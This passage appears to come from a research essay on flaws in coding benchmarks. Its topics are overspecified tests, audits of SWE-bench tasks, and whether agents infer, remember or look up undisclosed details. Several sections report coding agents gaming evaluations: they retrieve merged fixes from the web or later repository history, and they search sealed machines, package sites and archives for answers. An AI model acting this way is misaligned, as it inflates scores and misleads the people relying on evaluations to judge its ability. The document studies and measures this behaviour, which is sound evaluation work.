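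Du and colleagues applied this rule to CooperBench, which tests whether agents can add two interacting features to the same codebase. In one task, the specification calls a parameter `compress`, but the tests use `compression`. An agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail. An agent that passes by using only `compression` has gone against its instructions, which is a good reason to check its transcript. A task from click, a library for command-line programs, describes the required error handling in general terms, but the tests require the exact text "Editing failed".

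They count both as definite defects, and distinguish them from ambiguities, where several behaviours fit the specification but the tests accept only one. In another click task, the specification requires a `ValueError` for a negative batch size but doesn't give the exception for a number of inputs that isn't a multiple of the batch size. The tests require a `TypeError`. A developer would probably check what click does in similar cases. If it consistently raises a `TypeError`, existing code may settle the detail; otherwise it stays open. Du and colleagues' inventory records only that the specification leaves it undetermined.

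Their audit excluded 183 of 652 feature pairs. They conducted it alongside runs of their own system, which had failed 123 of the excluded pairs and passed 21, so the exclusions raised its score. They applied the same exclusions to rival systems, whose scores also rose. This is a reason to treat the ambiguities with more caution, though it doesn't undermine cases like `compress`, where anyone can compare the two names.

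### Conventions visible only in code

Published methods differ on whether an undocumented convention can create a requirement. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, includes requirements that follow from the issue together with the repository's documented behaviour, but excludes undocumented conventions. This limit is sensible for an auditor trying to show that a passing patch is wrong, since it would be harsh to condemn working code for breaking a convention that nobody wrote down. But it would be too strict for deciding whether an agent had an honest reason to match an undocumented detail.

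Lieret and colleagues instruct agents to accept two sources of expected behaviour. One is the project's user-facing documentation, which includes docstrings (descriptions inside the code), type annotations, and any standard or mathematical definition that the project's developers say it follows. The other is a small set of universal expectations, for example that software shouldn't delete a user's data by accident. Agents may not rely on guesses about what maintainers intended or users would like, or on familiarity with the project from training.

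They later had a language-model agent look for evidence behind each bug, and also let it cite existing tests, callers, names and similar functions. The agent had to quote exact lines from the old code and couldn't use the new test as evidence for itself. The table covers the 4,023 bugs with any evidence specific to the repository and gives the share for which the agent cited each kind. A bug can have several kinds.

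| Evidence | In the agents' instructions? | Share of bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Existing test | Not listed | 88.1% |
| Consistency within the code, such as saving and reloading giving the same data | Not listed | 82.4% |
| Docstring | Yes | 57.9% |
| Other documentation | Yes | 47.7% |
| Similar function elsewhere | Not listed | 39.3% |
| Name or built-in check | Not listed | 28.4% |
| Standard that the project refers to | Yes | 11.1% |
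| Mathematical or scientific definition | Yes | 9.5% |
| Caller or example | Not listed | 8.3% |
| Type annotation | Yes | 7.7% |

The two most common kinds are missing from the instructions. Aggarwal and Hu's scale is broader in principle, because it accepts existing patterns and standard exception types. In practice, their judges see only the specification and the changes to the test files, so they can flag a test as unfair when code they couldn't see would have settled the detail. Aggarwal and Hu also give weight to general programming knowledge, which Lieret and colleagues exclude from both lists. For example, experienced Python programmers know that a `ValueError` is the usual response to a bad value, even if the repository has no example of one.

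Much of the disagreement arises because the lists serve different purposes. Lieret and colleagues' agents receive no issue, so the evidence that a behaviour is a bug has to come from the repository. On SWE-bench, the issue already identifies the bug, and the agent needs the code only for the details. The wide list is better suited to finding those details. The agent can read the existing tests and callers, and a maintainer would expect it to.

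Even with the wide list, a repository can support the main point of a test without supporting all of it. Lieret and colleagues' agent found repository evidence for the main failure in 99.95% of the bugs it classified. In a stricter review, the agent had to find support for every material expectation in the tests, and it succeeded for only 87.6% of the bugs. These bugs had already passed a filter against overly specific tests. The remaining 12.4% is an upper limit on the share of these bugs whose tests contain unsupported expectations, because the reviewing agent may have missed some evidence.

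### Finding the convention afterwards

Somebody who already knows what the test requires can usually find a convention to match. Suppose that Django's date widget, which returns invalid values unchanged, also wrote a zero for each field the user had left empty. Returning invalid values unchanged would be the closer precedent, and it leads to a different answer from `"0-0-0"`. But a defender of `"0-0-0"` could cite the zeros for empty fields instead and call three zeros a natural extension of that convention. If the defender may choose the precedent after reading the test, almost any match can be defended as ordinary engineering.

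The best reply is that evidence for a convention must be available before anyone sees the tests. A reviewer could read the issue and the old repository, write down which conventions apply and what they predict, and only then open the test file. The `sep` alias passes this check, since a reviewer can search for callers without the tests. The string `"0-0-0"` probably doesn't, because most reviewers would predict that the widget returns the submitted values. Lieret and colleagues partly meet this standard by refusing to count the new test as evidence. But their reviewing agent could read the test while it searched, so it may have found support for details it wouldn't have predicted.

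The reply is less useful when there is little evidence. One function called `get_visibility` is a precedent, but it is hard to say how many such names make a convention. Lieret and colleagues had three language models judge about 9,000 candidate bugs by the narrow list, and in 21% of cases the models disagreed about whether the repository revealed the expected behaviour. Four human reviewers later judged 50 sampled bugs on this point and accepted 49 by at least three votes to one, but the models had already removed the doubtful cases from that sample.

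Finding a reviewer who hasn't seen the answer is also difficult, because a language model may have been trained on the fix. Lieret and colleagues instruct the model to ignore any prior knowledge of a project, but this doesn't guarantee that it will, so its prediction of a convention could still come from the fix in its training data.

Even a careful prediction shows only that a developer could have worked out the detail from the code, not that the agent did. An agent that remembered `get_annotation` from training can point to `get_visibility` as easily as one that read the file and followed its pattern.

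## Tests that demand more than the task states

Tests like the ones for `get_annotation` are common. Since 2025, auditors have estimated that between 5% and 35% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro are flawed. The estimates vary partly because the auditors examined different tasks and counted different things as flaws.

### The tasks that o3 failed

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had material flaws in their tests or descriptions.

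In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict and enforced implementation details, such as the name `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, they checked functionality that the description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI's example of unmentioned functionality is sympy-18199, a task from the mathematics library SymPy. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. A user noticed that it misses the root 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. If *p* is prime, like 17, zero is then the only root, so a short check would fix the bug. But the pull request also fixed two other issues and made the function work when *p* is composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers, which is a harder problem. If *p* is 8, for instance, the equation *x*³ = 0 has four roots: 0,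 2, 4 and 6.

The specification describes only the missing-zero issue, while the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues. An agent can't pass this task by picking the most likely name or wording, because it has to add a feature the specification doesn't mention. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) compared every task in SWE-bench Verified with the pull request and discussions behind it, and found 12 in which the pull request resolves several issues but the agent sees only one.

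The 59.4% figure is the share of bad tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked those tasks because o3 kept failing them, and flawed tests are one of the main reasons a good model fails, so bad tasks were likely overrepresented. The audit found 82 of them, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. That is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, and some of those may have equally strict tests that o3 happened to satisfy.

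### Ambiguity that the code can settle

OpenAI at first advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but five months later its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) withdrew that advice. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were identified as broken, or 34.1%.

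The investigating agents had access to the repository, so they could study nearby code and the project's conventions before deciding that a description was incomplete. The unstated exception in the click task would be a resolvable ambiguity if click consistently raised a `TypeError` in similar cases, and true underspecification otherwise. The agents could also run the tests and look for failures that many models shared. However, they could see what the tests required, which could have biased them toward finding a convention that matched.

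Some defects don't depend on conventions. In one task, the agent has to convert entries in a table of contents to text, and the instructions specify the spacing down to the character. Their example begins with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that copies the example exactly will fail.

OpenAI's totals also include tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between the two totals, so the engineers did not necessarily find many more tests that demand too much.

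### Two model judges

This expert review is expensive to repeat for every new benchmark, so Aggarwal and Hu tested whether language models could do part of it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored every task from its specification and test patch, using the four-point scale on which a 3 or 4 means that some reasonable correct fix would fail the tests. The models flagged a task only if both gave it at least a 3.

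Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on tasks already known to be overspecified or fine. OpenAI had left some of the overspecified tasks out of SWE-bench Verified after all three reviewers said the tests might reject valid fixes. The others came from SWE-Bench Pro, and a later project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, had repaired them for the same reason. All three reviewers had approved the fine tasks, and at least 90% of the top 30 public submissions had solved each one, with patches that differed substantially from one another.

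They used 138 of these tasks to develop the judges' instructions and kept 206 for a single final test. In that test, the pair flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 fine ones (4%). Claude alone did exactly as well as the pair, while GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have flagged 18% of the fine tasks. The judges caught 97% of the overspecified tasks from SWE-bench but only 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro, whose longer specifications state more of the details.

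These results are good, but the test included only clear cases, on which people or agents had already agreed. The judges agreed less on full benchmarks, which also contain doubtful cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, fell from 0.82 in the final test to about 0.6. Nobody has measured which judges are right on borderline tasks.

Across the full benchmarks, the pair flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, which explains some of the gap but not most of it. Among tasks that OpenAI's reviewers expected to take an engineer under 15 minutes, the submissions still solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest.

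### Regrading the failures

A low success rate does not prove that the failed patches were correct, because the judges might be good at spotting tasks that are hard for some other reason. Aggarwal and Hu therefore loosened the flagged tests and regraded existing patches. From the top 30 submissions, they took every patch that had failed at least one evaluation test but no regression test, which gave 2,186 patches on 108 of the flagged tasks.

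Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests. It saw the specification, the reference fix and the judges' explanations, but none of the agents' patches, and its instructions were to loosen only what the specification left open. It could also decline, and did so on 15 tasks because it thought the tests matched the specification. Each rewritten test had to meet three conditions:

- At least one evaluation test still had to fail on the unfixed code.
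- The reference fix had to pass every test.
- Patches that had solved the original task still had to solve it.

Rewritten tests for 93 tasks met all three. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) then passed, counting every patch on the other 15 tasks as a failure.

Loosening any test will let more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. When they forced Claude to loosen one requirement in each task, 29% of 417 failed patches passed. Five tasks accounted for 96 of these 120 passes, and only 8% of the patches passed on the other 74 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read some of the patches from the five tasks. In four of them, the patches they read fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

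The researchers also gave Claude the same instructions for both groups of tasks, without the judges' explanations and with permission to decline. It declined all 79 unflagged tasks and loosened the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged ones, after which 49% of the patches on flagged tasks passed. The comparison is weakened because Claude was also one of the two judges, so in declining the unflagged tasks it was partly repeating its own earlier judgment.

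A test that is too loose can also easily satisfy the first two conditions. In pylint-4661, a user asks for Pylint to stop keeping its data in its own folder in the home directory and to follow a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share/`. The original test requires the cache directory instead. None of the top 30 submissions passed it, and all 30 passed the rewritten version. At least one of the 30 had used the exact location the issue names. But the rewritten test accepts almost any full path that mentions Pylint, including `/tmp/pylint`, a temporary folder the issue gives no reason to use.

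One of the more convincing examples is django-11790, where the task is to restore the `maxlength` attribute on a login form's username field. The original test requires the value to be the integer 255, but many agents stored the text `'255'`, as Django's own code does elsewhere. Both produce the same web page. Of the 23 patches that Aggarwal and Hu regraded on this task, 22 passed once the test checked the page instead.

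If every newly passing patch counted as correct, the top 30 submissions would each gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper bound because they inspected only a small sample of the patches, and some may be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks. Forcibly loosening unflagged tests would have added only 2 to 6 tasks per submission, so overspecified tests probably do lower the scores substantially.

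### Stating the missing requirement

A benchmark's maintainers can also leave the test alone and tell the agent what the test requires. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) did this for many of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents found problems in the tasks, and 23 contracted engineers checked them. The team repaired or retired 480 tasks in all. The largest group had faults in the grading set-up, while in 141 tasks the main problem was a requirement that the instructions didn't state.

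One of these tasks comes from vuls, a security scanner that has to list the applications on a Mac. When vuls can't read an application's name, the hidden test requires it to report `Sample` for a program stored as `Sample.app`. The original instructions asked agents to preserve names exactly, so their code reported `Sample.app` or error text, and every run failed. After the engineers added a sentence telling the agent to remove the extension, all five systems solved the task.

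This is direct evidence that the agents had lacked a piece of information, not the ability to write the code. Dan and colleagues report similar results elsewhere. They repaired the instructions for 27 tasks, 18 of which no earlier configuration had solved, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. They also repaired the grading and tested some newer models, so the added text may not account for every improvement.

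*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that adding a requirement also changes what the task measures. An agent that passes the repaired vuls task can follow an instruction to drop `.app`, but the result doesn't show whether it would have worked this out from the code. To limit this problem, Dan and colleagues stated the behaviour that tests check but not how the reference fix produces it, and they discarded tasks where they couldn't separate the two. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then had to solve each task from the edited instructions.

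### Why the estimates differ

The oldest of these estimates is also the lowest. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 tasks that five leading submissions had all failed. They judged 14 of them invalid and extrapolated to an error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark.

| Audit | Estimate | Tasks examined closely | What counted | Who judged |
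|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 5–10% of Verified | 40 that five submissions failed | Unclear issue or restrictive tests | The two researchers |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | At least 16% of Verified | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | Material flaw in tests or description | At least six engineers per task |
| Wang and colleagues | 13.6% of Verified | All 500 | Mismatch between issue and pull request | The researchers, using project discussions |
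| Aggarwal and Hu | 23% of Verified, 35% of Pro | All 500 and all 731 | Some reasonable correct fix would fail | Two language models without the repository |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 27.4% or 34.1% of Pro | 286 that a filter had flagged | Any serious flaw, including lenient tests | Agents and a researcher, or five engineers per task |
| Dan and colleagues | 19% of Pro | All 731 | Instructions omit something the tests require | Agents and 23 engineers |

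The estimates vary partly because the studies sampled tasks differently. Brand and Denain assumed that tasks solved by at least three of their five submissions had no errors, while Aggarwal and Hu scored those tasks too.

The definitions differ more than the similar vocabulary suggests. Brand and Denain deliberately set a strict standard for the tasks and counted one as erroneous because its issue mentions negative hours and its tests also check negative minutes. Aggarwal and Hu would probably call that a closely related input and accept the test. Wang and colleagues' 13.6% includes pull requests that introduced new bugs, which don't necessarily make a test too demanding. They found only one task in the benchmark whose tests require an exact text or value missing from the issue, while Aggarwal and Hu's judges gave 78 tasks a 3, the score for tests that accept only one of several valid messages,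 values or orders. Different definitions alone can hardly explain a gap that large, so one of the two groups must have applied a much stricter standard.

Reviewers also disagree about how much a developer should infer from the codebase. Brand and Denain write that relying more on repository conventions could bring their estimate closer to 5%. Aggarwal and Hu's judges don't see the repository, so they can't look up its conventions. Dan and colleagues' engineers required the instructions to state any behaviour that the reference fix adds and a hidden test checks, even if a good developer might have inferred it.

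An audit's findings also depend on what the reviewer is asked. Jonathan Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, covers Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Gabor asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well each task's tests covered the requirements, then checked the 15 tasks with low ratings by hand. Two were false alarms, and Gabor lacked the expertise to judge three more. The confirmed problems included a task about recovering lost changes with the version-control program Git, which an agent could pass by copying the finished files from another folder. When Gabor applied a similar method to 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks, lenient tests were again the most common problem. An auditor who asks about coverage will mostly find tests that check too little, whereas Aggarwal and Hu asked only about tests that check too much.

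Gabor's second audit also found a test that requires a wrong answer. The test comes from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. It passes only if the condition "is not one of" is false for the number 3 and a list that doesn't contain 3, so an agent that implements the condition correctly will fail.

Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, counted patches instead of tasks. It ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks and had a language model judge the results. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Thirty tasks is a small sample, and Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result.

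Between about 15% and 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks seem to have tests that demand more than the task states. The lower figure is from OpenAI's audit and counts only tests that were too strict or checked functionality the task didn't mention. The upper figure is Aggarwal and Hu's. The range is harder to narrow for SWE-Bench Pro because Aggarwal and Hu had no tasks there that were known to be fine, so they couldn't measure how often they wrongly flagged a task.

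### How agents pass anyway

A failure on one of these tasks is weak evidence against an agent until somebody reads the patch. Passes are harder to interpret, and they are common. If the top 30 submissions solve 31% of the 117 flagged tasks on average, they pass about 36 each. Stronger models pass more. An agent that failed all 82 tasks in which OpenAI found flaws could score at most 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified. *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* reports a score of 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so the model must have passed at least 50 or so of the 82.

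GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible, and OpenAI took this as one of the first signs that the model had seen the fixes in training. That suspicion is reasonable for the group as a whole, but it does not establish how the model passed any particular task. The reviewers judged tasks "almost impossible" while looking for other valid solutions, and even an unfair test may require the most likely choice, which a model could make without having seen the fix.

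In Aggarwal and Hu's four false flags, both judges pointed to a choice that the tests require but the specification leaves open, such as the order of a list after removing duplicates, the wording of an error message or the shape of an array. Nearly all the top submissions pass these tasks anyway, so Aggarwal and Hu infer that agents generally make the choices the tests require.

The high pass rate is partly a result of the selection rule, which counted a task as fine only if at least 90% of the top submissions solved it. The four cases therefore show that agents sometimes converge on the expected choice, but not how often. The patches also differed substantially, so they were not all line-by-line copies of one memorized fix. The models could still have memorized the one detail that mattered, because many of them probably learned from the same public code.

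How surprising an agent's match is therefore depends on what other agents did. If 28 of 30 agents return a list in the same order, another agent that does the same needs no special explanation, though all of them may have learned it from the same source. An agent that passed the original test in pylint-4661 would be much more surprising, because the issue points to one folder, the test requires another and all 30 submissions failed. A reviewer would have good reason to read that agent's transcript. It might show that the agent had found the fix online, or that it had read how Pylint used the folder, noticed that the files were only a cache and chosen the better location.

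## Whether a matching detail was inferred, remembered or looked up

An agent that matches a detail the task didn't state may have inferred it from the repository, remembered it from training or looked it up during the run. The score is valid only if the agent inferred the detail. Looking it up may also be misconduct, depending on the agent's instructions, but an agent can hardly be blamed for remembering it.

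Researchers disagree about whether an agent may legitimately use a fix it remembers. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) treats recall as honest work because the model already has the knowledge when the run begins. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) calls it a shortcut when the agent writes code from a remembered fix, but allows the agent to speculate about the fix in its reasoning. The second rule makes more sense for judging the score, though Gui's is better for judging the agent.

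### The `edit_only` parameter

GPT-5.2's run on django-14725 is one of the clearest cases of memory. In Django, a model formset is a group of forms on one web page through which people edit several database records at once. In the original request on Django's bug tracker, *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, Graham complains that developers had no reliable way to let visitors edit existing records without also letting them add new ones. The maintainers eventually merged an option called `edit_only`, which skips the step that saves new records. Patil (2019), in *GSoC Task 6*, describes writing the first version and calls the work straightforward. The hidden tests use the option by name, so most of the difficulty for an agent is getting that name right.

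The specification doesn't explicitly require the parameter, but Graham asks for an "edit only" view of objects in the first sentence of the ticket. An agent could easily turn that phrase into a parameter name, as Patil may have done. Rav (2016), in a mailing-list post about the same ticket, proposed `can_create` instead. After the maintainers had merged `edit_only`, another developer commented on the ticket that `can_add` might be more consistent, because Django already had options beginning with `can_`. The name that passes, `edit_only`, therefore follows the ticket's wording rather than the codebase's convention, which suggests names that would fail.

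GPT-5.2's reasoning in this run removes most of the doubt about whether it remembered `edit_only`. The model refers to `edit_only` as an existing parameter, guesses that Django added it around version 4.1 or 4.2, and concludes that the code at hand might be older. If it had invented the name from the ticket's wording, it would have had no reason to wonder when Django introduced it. The version number itself is weak evidence, because the model had already noticed that it was working on a development copy of 4.1.

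OpenAI traces knowledge of `edit_only` to Django's release notes. The notes for version 4.1 announce the option and name two functions that accept it, so a model could have learned the name and where it belongs without seeing the fix. Many Django programmers know it too. Learning the name this way is less serious than memorizing a patch, but it distorts the score just as much, because a model that doesn't know the name could write equally good code, call the option `can_create` and fail.

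It would be odd to accuse GPT-5.2 of misconduct for using ordinary knowledge of a popular framework. A rule against using memory would also be awkward to follow here, because an agent that obeyed it strictly might have to avoid a name it knew to be right, even though the ticket suggests that name.

### How much a matching name proves

Most transcripts contain no such remark, so a reviewer often has little evidence besides the name. The name is stronger evidence when an honest developer would be unlikely to choose it.

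Suppose, for illustration, that an agent remembers the fix in 20 of every 100 runs and uses the fix's name in 90% of those, which gives 18 matches. If an honest developer would choose that name only 5% of the time, the other 80 runs add 4 matches, so 18 of the 22, or about 82%, come from memory. If the name is conventional and an honest developer would choose it 60% of the time, the other 80 runs add 48 matches, so only 18 of the 66, or about 27%, come from memory. That is barely above the 20% the reviewer would have estimated before seeing the match.

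In general, if *r* is the share of runs in which the agent remembers the fix, *m* the chance that it then uses the name, and *h* the chance that an honest developer would use it, then

P(memory, given a match) = *rm* / (*rm* + (1 − *r*)*h*)

All of these inputs are invented, but experiments on naming suggest that 5% is realistic for an arbitrary name. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) estimates the chance that two developers independently give something the same name by summing the squares of each name's share of the answers. The median was 6.9%. Two follow-up studies, *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021) and *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024), found 4.9% and 6.0%. In the 2024 study, the most popular name for a variable took between 6% and 45% of the answers, depending on the variable. A developer with a file of similar names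 to imitate would presumably match more often.

The share of honest developers who would follow the ticket's wording and choose `edit_only` seems to be between 5% and 60%. If it is a third, a match would raise the probability that the model remembered the name from 20% to about 40%. That isn't enough to accuse a model of cheating, and in GPT-5.2's case the written reasoning is far stronger evidence than the name.

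Several matches are more informative than one. The tests in pylint-4551 need `infer_node` as well as `get_annotation`. Suppose an honest developer would choose `get_annotation` 60% of the time and `infer_node` 5% of the time. If the choices are independent, 3% would choose both. If an agent that remembers the fix gets both names right 90% of the time, memory accounts for about 88% of the double matches. Assuming independence probably overstates this share, though, because a developer who thinks like the original author about one name may do so about the other.

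Anthropic uses a Claude-based auditor to estimate the probability that a model had memorized the reference fix, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The auditor compares each patch with the fix. Verbatim code and distinctive comments raise the estimate, but the auditor discounts overlap that a competent solver would produce anyway.

### What OpenAI's contamination probe can show

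The starting figure of 20% matters as much as the name, and a test of what a model remembers can help set it. OpenAI built such a test for SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to draw out what they remembered about the task. Over 15 turns, GPT-5 could change the instructions and the question, and could write the opening words of the other model's answer.

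After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new task-specific information had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases to make sure the questioner hadn't given away too much. OpenAI then manually reviewed the strong cases it published. It reports that every model it tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, but it doesn't report how many tasks.

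Some published examples are stronger evidence than others. Gemini received only the task identifier, django-11099, and requested no further information. It produced the corrected pattern for checking usernames, which replaces the `$` at the end with `\Z`. This is hard to explain without memory of the task or the fix.

GPT-5.2's answer for django-11451 matches the reference fix less exactly than OpenAI suggests. Django was making an unnecessary database query when someone tried to log in without a username. The model reproduced the new condition, `if username is None or password is None`, word for word from memory, but put it a few lines too early. Django sometimes receives the username under another label, such as "email", and the reference fix checks for that before applying the condition. The model's version would stop before that check and lock those users out.

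The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence that the model remembered the fix. Opus quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy, but the reference fix deletes those lines, so they were already in the repository. The questioner had also mentioned that the change stopped an automatic conversion. Opus clearly remembered Astropy's old source code, but any agent working on the task could open and read that code.

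A strong result makes memory more plausible for that model on that task, but it doesn't establish that the model used the memory in a particular run. The questioner had the answer and 15 chances to extract it. An agent repairing a bug gets no such prompting, and it may work the detail out from the code even if it could have recalled it. A clean result doesn't rule out memory, because a different question might have elicited the answer. OpenAI also chose models that don't reason at length before answering, so it did not probe the model whose reasoning mentioned `edit_only`.

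In the worked example, suppose a strong probe result raised the starting probability of memory from 20% to 80%. A conventional name would then raise it only to about 86%, so nearly all of the suspicion would come from the probe.

### How often agents look up the fix

Lookup is easier to study than memory, partly because researchers can block it and see how scores change. Successful lookup seemed rare in 2025. CAISI used a language model to search its logs and had people confirm every successful case. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with one attempt at each, o3 solved two by reading a newer version of the code. The four other models solved none that way, although Claude Opus 4 saw some later changes in the repository's history. On the 40 hacking challenges of Cybench, GPT-5 found the answer online three times and o3 once. Attempts were much more common than successes, and CAISI warns that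 its search may have missed cases.

By June 2026, lookup was common in at least some set-ups. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports a study by Cursor, which sells coding tools and trains its own model, Composer. An auditing agent read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without knowing which runs had passed. In 57% of all runs, Opus had found the merged fix or the repaired file on the public web, and in 9% it had found the fix in the repository's later history. Of the passing runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

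Cursor then removed the history and blocked web access except to a list of approved package sources. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

If 63% of Opus 4.8's passes involved a retrieved fix, those passes contributed about 55 points to its score, but closing the lookup routes lowered the score by only 14. So the model could apparently pass about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix, either by working it out or by remembering it. Dan and colleagues found something similar while revising SWE-Bench Pro. A frontier model had copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed, and it still passed 237 of them once they blocked GitHub. A pass that involved a lookup therefore doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the task itself.

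Dan and colleagues also describe SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repaired version of the benchmark that blocks sites hosting code and hides leftover test files. After these changes, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Chance alone should produce roughly equal numbers of changes each way, so chance probably explains only a small part of the loss.

These drops don't measure cheating precisely. Closing the network can also interfere with honest work, for example when an agent needs a package that isn't on the approved list. Jain adds that the size of the drop depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working. Cursor had also used old copies of the task environments, from before SWE-bench removed the later history. Dan and colleagues ran the newer Claude Opus 5 on the revised SWE-Bench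 Pro with an open network and found that it contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs.

### Telling agents not to look

Ludwig and colleagues tested whether a written instruction could substitute for a closed network. They ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, with three runs per task. The instruction told the agents to build their own solution from the repository and not to use upstream code, later history or memorized fixes. The table gives the share of runs that passed.

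| Model | Network open | Network closed | Network open, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

The instruction lowered the scores by almost as much as closing the network did, which is good evidence that both removed the benefit of lookup. A panel of three language models also judged the transcripts, and the share of runs with an attempted shortcut, whether by lookup or memory, fell from 61–90% to 10–14%. People who checked a sample of Qwen's runs agreed with the panel on 87.8% of attempts and 82.3% of successes.

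The results for memory are harder to interpret. With the network closed and the later history removed, the panel judged that between 15% and 26% of runs still passed with the help of a shortcut, and memory seems the most likely source of most of these shortcuts. With the instruction, that share fell to between 3% and 7%, but the scores stayed level or rose slightly. The models may have solved those tasks themselves, or they may have kept using what they remembered without writing it down. A judge who reads transcripts could hardly tell the difference.

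### Searching when there is nothing to find

Sealing the environment doesn't stop agents from trying to look up the answer. Gui gave eight models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects: Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. No public benchmark contains these tasks. The agents couldn't access the network, see later project history or change files. Each model had three runs per task.

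Nearly every model went looking for the answer anyway. Agents usually tried to solve the task honestly first. When they got stuck, they searched the repository for later changes, then its internal storage, then the rest of the machine. Models searched for the answer on all but two tasks. Those two were among the tasks on which the models' results varied least, which Gui takes as a sign that they were easier. Gui suggests that the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked the answers, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

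The tasks are called unseen because they come from a private collection, but the projects and their fixes are public. In one transcript, GLM-5.3-Flash was working on a bug in FFmpeg and recalled that the project had once fixed it, so it tried to download the current code. When that failed, it worked out a repair by analysis. Under Gui's rules, recalling the earlier fix was honest, but trying to download the code was not.

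Gui's count probably includes some innocent behaviour. Gui treats listing the machine's installed libraries as a serious sign, though a programmer might do that for ordinary reasons. Gui concedes this for one task, about a faulty build system, where every model inspected the installed packages.

That task produced the only flag for Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Cursor had caught the same model retrieving fixes in most of its runs. The two studies used different prompts, tools and tasks, and Gui's agents could only read files, so a model that behaves well in one set-up may not do so in another.

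### Older releases, documentation and similar projects

Some sources are harder to classify than a copy of the fix. Poolside, a company that trains coding models, encountered several after one of its models improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend of training. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin explain that the model had been reading fixes in the repositories' later history. When they removed that history, agents turned to GitHub, and when they blocked GitHub, the agents turned to package sites and web archives.

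For tasks made from old bugs, a reasonable check is whether a developer could have used the same source the day before the fix. The source code of a dependency (a library the project relies on) usually passes this check. Adams and colleagues hesitated to block GitHub partly because they wanted agents to be able to read such code.

Consulting an older release of the project should also be allowed. In one of Poolside's examples, an agent working on Astropy tried and failed to download a version it described as much older, to see how a function had worked before recent changes. Comparing broken code with an earlier working version is a standard way to find a bug, though Adams and colleagues list this example among attempts to find reference solutions. The release date matters more than the version number, because maintainers sometimes add new fixes to old versions.

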